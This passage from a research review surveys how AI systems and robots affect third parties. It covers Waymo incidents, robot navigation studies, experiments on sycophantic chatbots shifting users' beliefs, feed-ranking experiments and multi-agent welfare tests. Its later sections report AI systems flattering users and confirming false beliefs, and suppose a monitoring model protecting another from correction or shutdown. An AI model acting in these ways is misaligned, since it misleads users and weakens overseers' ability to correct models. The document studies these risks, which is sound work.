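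In simulated lane changes, a larger λ made the car leave a bigger gap in front of the other driver, or merge behind instead. In another simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and its courtesy term covered only one oncoming driver. With a high enough λ, it backed up to block a car behind it until the oncoming driver had passed. Like the fence around the garden in *Be Considerate*, this protected one party by obstructing another.

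Sun and colleagues also used 153 recorded lane changes from a California motorway. They fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of these, then used both to predict the other 53. The function with the courtesy term predicted paths closer to those the drivers took. This suggests that human drivers are courteous, although the extra term may partly reflect caution that the simple safety term missed. Nobody drove alongside a courteous car in this research, and the simulation gave the car the other driver's exact cost function. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to set and that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is difficult.

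### How researchers measure success

Studies of social navigation measure three main effects on people: intrusion, such as how close the robot came; delay, such as how much people slowed down or left their path; and comfort, which researchers assess with questionnaires. The questionnaire in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), for example, covered how comfortable participants were with the robot's movement and speed, how smoothly it moved, and whether it kept an appropriate distance.

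*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) sets out eight principles for robots: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and suitability to the context. It also gives guidelines for choosing metrics, test scenarios, benchmarks, datasets and simulators, and proposes a common software interface so that researchers can compare results. The principles don't settle conflicts between comfort and efficiency, such as the one Stratton and colleagues found, so a designer still has to decide how much slower a hospital robot should be to put visitors at ease.

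The viewpoint shown to participants can also change their ratings. In *Point of View* (2026), participants judged identical robot paths from overhead and from a pedestrian's position, nearby and further away. Their ratings of how sociable and how disturbing the robot was differed significantly between viewpoints. Overhead animations, which are cheap to make, may therefore poorly predict how people feel when a robot passes them.

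Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, propose human empowerment as an additional metric. It measures how much people's actions can influence their future. They argue that empowerment falls gradually as people lose room to move, whereas a discomfort measure that registers only close encounters stays at zero until a robot is very near. An earlier paper, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used people's empowerment as a robot's reward. It noted that a robot maximising its own empowerment would try to push others away.

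Baddam and colleagues simulated a robot and several people who started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. They ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods. Average empowerment fell as people met in the middle and was lower in larger crowds. It also distinguished between the methods in every pair except one.

The measure has a serious flaw if used alone. A collision ends the trial but barely lowers the average, so a method with a low success rate can still have high empowerment, as Baddam and colleagues acknowledge. One of their methods, which drove in a straight line at constant speed, succeeded in only 5% of trials. Other pedestrians also reduce a person's room to move, so measuring the robot's side effect would require comparing the same crowd with and without the robot. No real people took part, and Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to check whether the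 measure matches people's perceptions.

### The limits of short laboratory trials

In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 volunteers walked past a robot and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The average rating didn't rise over five consecutive trials, but this is weak evidence about what would happen over months, when people might come to trust the robot, get tired of it or learn to take advantage of it. The participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a hidden operator controlled it, so the ratings don't show how comfortable people would be with a robot's own decisions. The researchers also expected volunteers to give favourable ratings, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots.

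The trials in Stratton and colleagues' study lasted about three and a half minutes on average. The researchers told participants to walk at a natural pace and not to talk. This made the trials easier to compare, but it ruled out some of the ways people normally deal with an obstruction, such as asking a colleague to move the robot. Participants also had no urgent reason to hurry. Stratton and colleagues cite a longer test that ran for six days in the hallways of a store, but they note that such studies take a lot of time and money.

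Everyone in these laboratory studies had also agreed to meet a robot. People who dislike or fear robots are less likely to volunteer. A wheelchair user in a narrow corridor may be unable to step aside as a robot predicts. Each trial involved only one robot. Stepping aside once might delay a pedestrian by only a second, but someone who meets 30 delivery robots on the way to work would lose half a minute every morning.

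## Observations of self-driving cars and delivery robots in public

Firefighters, schoolchildren and pedestrians in several American cities now share the streets with robots, though they never agreed to do so. Most public records of these encounters concern Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that scale, even rare mistakes happen repeatedly, but the public learns of them mainly through complaints, and Waymo keeps much of its data confidential.

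### Stopping for school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

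The rule was meant to be considerate by not delaying the bus, but it endangered the children getting on and off, who needed protection most.

Waymo agreed to a software recall after its cars illegally passed school buses, but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a letter listing 19 illegal passes in Austin, the company had been asked to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defects investigation, asked whether it would comply. In November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

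Self-driving cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

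In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

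The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year after the fix. If there were 10 incidents in the first period and 11 in the second, the monthly rate would have fallen by about 80%.

Data on exposure are also missing. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, or one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. A fair comparison would need the share of encounters with a stopped bus that ended in an illegal pass, for both Waymo and human drivers on the same streets. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but the recall report includes no figures.

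In the January case, cameras on the bus filmed every vehicle, which allows a limited comparison. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. One bus stop isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that counting only Waymo's violations leaves out much of the danger to the children.

### Blocking emergency crews

A car that stops when it can't work out what to do may be safe for its passenger and still block a fire engine. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counted about 50 written fire department reports of interference by early August that year. Cars had blocked fire stations and routes to emergencies, driven into fire scenes, and hit or nearly hit crews or equipment. In one report that Mission Local (2023) published, a driverless Cruise car kept moving towards firefighters and their hoses until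 a firefighter smashed its window. KALW (2023) similarly counted 55 episodes in six months. Waymo and Cruise did not disclose counts of their own.

The problem was national by July 2026, when NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called on developers to fix this immediately, but did not say how many incidents had occurred. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports another case, in which a Dallas deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the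 way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion.

These figures can't show whether interference is becoming more common, because San Francisco counted every written report in one city, while TechCrunch counted only cases in which someone had to take over the car. They also don't measure the overall effect on emergency services. Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo's data suggest its cars cause significantly fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers. Fewer crashes mean fewer ambulance calls, but that doesn't help someone whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled car.

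### Many cars at once

The best-documented joint side effect of self-driving cars happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. Many of the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stalled. The table combines Waymo's figures with city records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Event | Number | Origin of the figure |
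|---|---|---|
| A Waymo stalled for more than two minutes | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Someone may have had to retrieve the car | Up to 64 | City estimate from Waymo's figures |
| Someone reported an incident with a self-driving car to the city | 42 | Calls and staff reports |
| A Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle | 7 | The same reports |
| A Waymo hindered the fire department | 3 | Fire department dispatch records |

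In one of the last three cases, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. On the previous Saturday, the city had identified only six incidents of any kind involving self-driving cars.

On 20 December, so many stalled Waymo cars requested remote assistance at once that the company fell behind, both in assisting the cars and in answering its hotline for emergency services. Waymo gave this explanation at a public hearing described by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. Even a car that stalled harmlessly in a side street could therefore add to the backlog and prolong the delay for an ambulance stuck behind another car.

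SFMTA acknowledges that it is difficult to separate the disruption Waymo's cars caused from the effects of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most had nothing to do with self-driving cars. Waymo's effect should be measured against the same blackout without its fleet, when other vehicles would still have crowded the dark junctions. However, the 42 reports are an undercount, because city staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. Waymo has detailed records of the stoppages but has claimed that they are confidential.

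Events other than blackouts can also affect a whole fleet at once. KQED reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

Navigation apps can cause a joint side effect even when every car has a human driver. A driver who takes a side street to save two minutes adds one car to it, which residents would hardly notice. If an app recommends the same street to hundreds of drivers in a morning, residents may struggle to get out of their driveways. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a small town near a busy bridge into New York, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour for this reason. The closures show that the town took the problem seriously, but not how much of the traffic the apps had caused. Traffic counters can't distinguish drivers who followed an app from those who found the short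 cut themselves. Measuring the apps' effect would require counts from before and after they spread, along with counts from similar streets that they didn't recommend.

### What regulators and Waymo changed

After the blackout, Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had per car.

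California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The state can also limit the size of a company's fleet, which helps control the combined effects of many cars that no rule for a single car could prevent. Companies must report how far their cars drive and how often they become immobilised, so researchers may eventually be able to calculate immobilisation rates instead of relying on complaints.

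IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that another California law will allow fines of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a driverless car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. A car that held up a fire engine for 20 minutes could do serious harm and still fall below that threshold. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

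### More assertive driving

Waymo has also made its cars less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, described the aim as "confidently assertive" driving in WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He explained that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. The article's reporter told WUKY (2025) that Waymo maintains its cars are still designed to respect the rules of the road.

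One San Francisco pedestrian noticed the difference at a crossing, when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He was startled, but the drivers behind the car may have been glad. Waiting longer is more considerate to the person crossing but delays everyone queuing behind, so a company that adjusts its cars' assertiveness is deciding how to weigh these people's interests. The company also has a commercial interest in shorter trips. Ludwick's explanation doesn't show how much delay the change saved, or whether it led to more close calls.

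The explanation also gives little support to the game-theory prediction that pedestrians will take advantage of cars that always yield. Cars can disrupt traffic by being too passive even if nobody takes advantage of them.

### People who take advantage

There is still little direct evidence that people exploit cautious cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports one driver's admission and comments from other people who thought Waymos had become more aggressive. To find out how common this exploitation is, researchers would have to compare how often drivers and pedestrians cut in front of Waymos and ordinary cars at the same junctions. They would also need to separate exploitation from people using their right of way.

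Some people are openly hostile to self-driving cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandals attacking a Waymo and leaving its passenger helpless inside. Attackers can trap a car that won't move while someone is standing in front of it, so the caution that protects pedestrians can endanger the passenger. News reports of such attacks don't show how often they happen per trip, or how often people attack taxis with human drivers.

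Researchers have studied hostility more systematically with smaller robots. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when such abuse was likely and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could leave before the abuse began. This reduced the abuse in the mall. The robot didn't have to retaliate or become less considerate, but the children could still disrupt its work by causing it to leave.

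For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had mistreated a robot. Most were curious about its reactions or enjoyed the abuse, and about half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing. A self-driving car that yields less often could discourage drivers from cutting in to save time, but a child who wants to see a reaction might find a more assertive robot even more interesting.

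### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots share the pavement with people who may be unable to step around them. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot blocked the ramp up to the pavement. The traffic lights were about to change, and she was stuck in the road. She described the incident in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), and the university paused its trial of the robots.

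Someone on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot and might not have noticed a problem. A robot that judges harm by what the average pedestrian can do will misjudge cases like this, as in the example of the tall robot and the short cook.

One account shows that this can happen, but not how often. Complaints undercount the problem if wheelchair users start to avoid streets where the robots operate, because someone who stays away has no incident to report. A count of blocked ramps would miss this avoidance too, so researchers would have to ask wheelchair users where they no longer go.

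## Studies of how AI use changes people's beliefs and preferences

People may not notice that an AI system has changed their views, so researchers usually have to compare groups of people who used different systems. They also have to decide which changes count as side effects. A person who asks an assistant a factual question wants their beliefs to change. Side effects are the changes the person didn't seek, such as confidence that the answer doesn't justify, or a political opinion picked up from a feed that ranks posts to attract clicks.

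### The wording of an answer

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the style of an answer matters. Each of 304 people in the United States judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion. They rated each claim on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI-generated answer, and then rated the claim again. The answers had either little or much supporting detail, and their tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly").

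People moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an assertive one. The content was the same in all three tones, so tone alone made a difference of up to 5 points. More detail added about 3.7 points. In 21% of cases, people switched sides to agree with the AI. The neutral tone, which was the most persuasive, was also the model's default, because the model didn't hedge unless the researchers told it to.

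In Wu and colleagues' study, the AI was always right on the factual claims, and the share of correct judgments rose from 63.3% to 80%. A penalty on every change in belief would have discouraged this improvement. On matters of opinion, the AI supported the participant half the time and opposed them the other half, yet people moved an average of 10.9 points towards the AI's position. Participants reconsidering on their own can't fully explain this shift, because they would have moved away from the AI about as often as towards it. The study measured beliefs right after each answer, so it doesn't show how long the changes last.

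### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. They consider "even numbers that go up by 2" and "any even numbers" equally likely, and 10 sequences fit the first rule while 1,000 fit the second. The assistant then shows them 8, 10, 12. If the user assumes it was picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, its probability is 1 in 10 under the first rule and 1 in 1,000 under the second, so they should now favour the first by 100 to 1. But if the assistant picked the sequence because it fitted the user's guess, it provides no evidence for either rule.

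Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that ideal reasoners in this position get no closer to the truth on average, although each tends to become more confident. (Sycophantic AI tends to agree with its users or flatter them.) They then tested 557 people on the same puzzle, with "any even numbers" as the true rule. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received a new sequence from a chatbot.

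| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery, since the difference between discovery rates of 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance. Confidence fell sharply among people given random sequences, which was mostly appropriate because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule. However, everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, and it was their only source of examples.

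### Decisions with and without a chatbot

A larger experiment that did include people without a chatbot found nearly the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to a more sycophantic one, or without any chat.

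The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't significantly widen it compared with no chatbot.

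Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts the chatbot mentions. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Learning from facts may explain why the results differ from those of the number puzzle, where the chatbot contributed only its choice of examples. But there is no correct amount to give a stranger, so it isn't clear that people became better off when their choices grew more alike, and this growing similarity could itself be a change they didn't request.

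### Advice about other people

When someone asks an AI for advice about a quarrel, the advice can also affect the other person involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether participants later did less to make amends.

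In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested 1,099 people and found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make users blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral AI did. The choice of comparison may help explain why the earlier experiments found an effect on a related question. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the non-sycophantic AI in those experiments as anti-sycophantic, and an AI that challenges users might make them more willing to apologise than they would be without any AI.

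The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is one of the few to test whether AI use changes what people want. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, people in the sycophantic AI group were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral AI group. The sycophantic AI group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

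These changes are small, and some people may welcome a new source of advice. But friends and family can contradict a user, so someone who consults them less often has fewer chances to discover when the AI is wrong.

### Changing the ranking of a feed

Social media feeds provide the best evidence from everyday use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave 4,965 American users of X either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The results depended on which feed people had used before.

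Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on users' views.

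The algorithm had led some people to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why switching the algorithm off changed so little, and why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. However, people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm may also differ in other ways from those who had been using it. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a company that tests its algorithm by switching it off for existing users could find no effect even though the algorithm has already changed their views.

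Changing how a social media feed ranks posts can change how people feel about the opposing political party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in 1,256 participants' X feeds for a week. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience of X.

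In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the rankings reduced the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual ranking on their phones. A platform that changed its ranking everywhere might have a larger effect.

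These experiments got different results partly because they used different baselines. A chronological feed can also be full of hostile posts from accounts the user follows, so replacing it with an algorithm may add little hostility overall. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* measured reactions to single posts, and found that tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did.

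### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments with a few thousand people can easily miss rare but serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude over one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, a language model did the reading. It rated each relevant conversation from none to severe for three kinds of risk:

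- **Reality distortion:** the AI confirms false or doubtful beliefs, such as a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

Of the three kinds of risk, reality distortion was the most common at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

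These rates measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent AI-drafted messages and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

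The distorted beliefs in these conversations were most often about what other people thought or felt. In some conversations, the AI called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and the user then ended the relationship.

The study can't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs or made the same decisions without Claude. Someone who already believes that the neighbours are spying on them may look for agreement anywhere. The model's ratings are also imprecise. They were within one level of the human ratings more than 95% of the time, but one level on a four-level scale can separate moderate from severe.

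### Training on short-term approval

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user had acted against their values or made a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. But they were above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings therefore gave some warning of harm, but only when users had noticed it.

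A developer who trains an assistant to earn immediate approval could thus reward it for confirming false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* tested for this using a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the preference model chose the best of up to 32 responses. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the responses it chose from, which suggests that training with it wouldn't make the problem much worse but wouldn't fix it either.

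Experiments have produced mixed results on how much agreement users want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with an objective AI at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for an ordinary one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may want more support with a personal problem than with an investment. User approval could therefore keep assistants about as flattering as they are now without making them ever more so.

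Clicks have a similar weakness as a training signal. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 715 users' feeds, describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. Asking users for ratings a month later might reveal some regrets, but not a false belief that the user never questioned.

### The quantity a penalty would need

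The small average effects in experiments are compatible with the severe cases in usage data. If 1 conversation in 1,300 moved someone's belief by 50 points and the rest had no effect, the average change would be about 0.04 points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. Experiments can show that an AI system caused a typical change over minutes or weeks. Usage data can reveal rare cases but, without a comparison group, can't show that the AI caused them.

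To penalise an AI system for changing someone's beliefs or preferences, a designer would need to know how these differ from what they would have been without the system, how long the difference lasts and whether it is harmful. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) propose similar conditions for saying that someone has let an AI form a belief for them. The belief must depend on what the AI said, the person must act on it, and it must persist across time and situations.

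None of these studies measures how AI use changes a particular person's beliefs or preferences over time. Conlon and Schwardmann compared real decisions with and without AI, but only within a single session. Ibrahim and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues followed people for weeks, but they report group averages, which can hide opposite changes. If a feed moved half its users 10 points left and the other half 10 points right, its average effect would be zero. Estimating the effect on one person requires a model of how that person would otherwise have changed, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated recommender users. Even with such a model, the designer would have to choose whether to judge a change by the person's old preferences or their new ones.

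A company could at least measure average effects over a longer period by randomly giving some people a more neutral assistant and surveying everyone for a year. The results from X suggest starting with new users, because switching existing users to a neutral assistant may not undo changes that have already happened.

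## Tests and incidents with language-model agents that affect third parties

An assistant that works for one person can affect people who never use it. It may send them messages, read what they wrote to its user, or book a room they needed. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants built around a single user that came to involve someone else, and identifies five ways this happens.

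| How other people become involved | Example |
|---|---|
| Several people use one assistant | Members of a family can read each other's conversations |
| The assistant deals with others for its user | It negotiates with someone or asks colleagues for information |
| Separate users rely on the same background systems | Two users' sessions share a data store that doesn't tell them apart |
| The user's files contain information about others | An assistant with access to email and calendars infers something sensitive about a friend |
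| The assistant's microphone or camera picks them up | A note-taking assistant records everyone in a meeting |

Some of the people in the first three rows are users, but people who only receive an assistant's messages or negotiate against it count as bystanders here. Together with the people in the last two rows, they fill about half of the roles the review recorded.

Many of the risks that language-model agents pose to third parties are familiar side effects. Scheduling agents committed to plans before finding out whether everyone affected was free. Assistants that gather information from colleagues can take up their time, which could become a serious burden if every employee had one. In one study, a person impersonating someone else got an assistant to broadcast false claims about a third person.

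Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the 118 cases of risk in the review. Another 70 had only a proposed response, and 16 had none. Some of the tested responses, such as filters that limit which voices reach the model, protect bystanders. Others protect the user from outsiders, for example by keeping an assistant loyal to its user when the other side in a negotiation pressures it. Chen and colleagues found no reliable method for turning several people's preferences into a plan that was both workable and fair.

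These figures are counts of the risks that researchers have described, so they don't measure how often assistants cause harm. The review also left out studies that didn't identify a specific risk.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, a published statement of how its Claude models should behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. If a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should, under the constitution, try to do whatever is most beneficial.

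Two of the rules that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces from this guidance apply directly to side effects. The first sets a higher standard for what Claude does without instructions, which by definition includes side effects. The second treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice. So in the earlier example of the flooded cellar, an assistant that drained the field itself would face a stricter standard than one that only advised the farmer to do it.

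Claude should also consider how many people an action could harm and whether they consented, and it shouldn't assume that refusing to help is safe. These rules cover what to consider but don't set a caring coefficient, so the model has to judge how much a stranger's loss counts against its user's gain.

In the September 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI told agents to control and communicate their side effects. Telling the user about a side effect protects a bystander only if the user cares enough to prevent it.

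### Regard for other agents

Published rules don't show how models behave when consideration has a cost. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with other AI models, rather than people, as the possible victims. By welfare regard, they mean a tendency to take into account, for others' own sake, whether one's actions would help or hurt them. The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested five models from different developers in seven settings. The four main ones were:

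- **Coworker:** The model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, so a second agent can't get any work done. The model can pause or cancel some of its own jobs.
- **Manager:** An agent working under the model receives hostile comments on its code. The model can comfort it or file a complaint.
- **Peer:** An agent with a separate task posts that it is struggling with a difficult proof. The model can comfort it or offer to help.
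- **Researcher:** A user asks the model to design an experiment that might harm another model, if models can be harmed. The model can object or build in protections.

The coworker setting is the closest to a test of side effects, because the model harms the other agent just by doing its own job. Grok 4.3 gave up its place in the queue most readily, followed by GPT-5.5. Averaged across all the settings, however, these two models showed the least regard for others, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most, largely by comforting other agents and protecting the subjects of experiments. A model's average score may therefore not show whether it gives up something another agent needs or only offers kind words.

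The other agent's relationship to the model may also matter. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted an agent they were managing 43% of the time and a struggling peer 14% of the time, possibly because a manager has some responsibility for the agents under it. If so, a bystander is more like the peer, since the model has no assigned duty towards either. However, the two agents also had different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role.

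Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own family. Within a single setting, one model's rate of regard could vary by up to 75 percentage points depending on which model was affected. Claude was also more considerate when it had to give up less to help and when the other agent expressed more distress. If models treat people the same way, people who don't express their distress will get less consideration than those who do.

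Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent regard. A model that gives up its place in a queue may see sharing as a means to a larger goal, and one that adds protections to an experiment may be avoiding anything that looks like harm. The motive affects what the model will do elsewhere. For example, a model that shares to get help later may stop when the other party has nothing to offer.

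Concern for other AI models could lead a model to harm people. For example, a model assigned to monitor another might protect it from correction or shutdown, although Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has shown a link between concern for other models' welfare and such collusion in current models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, agents' favours to one another often harmed an absent team, and a penalty reduced the harm but also some of the help.

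### The July 2026 incident

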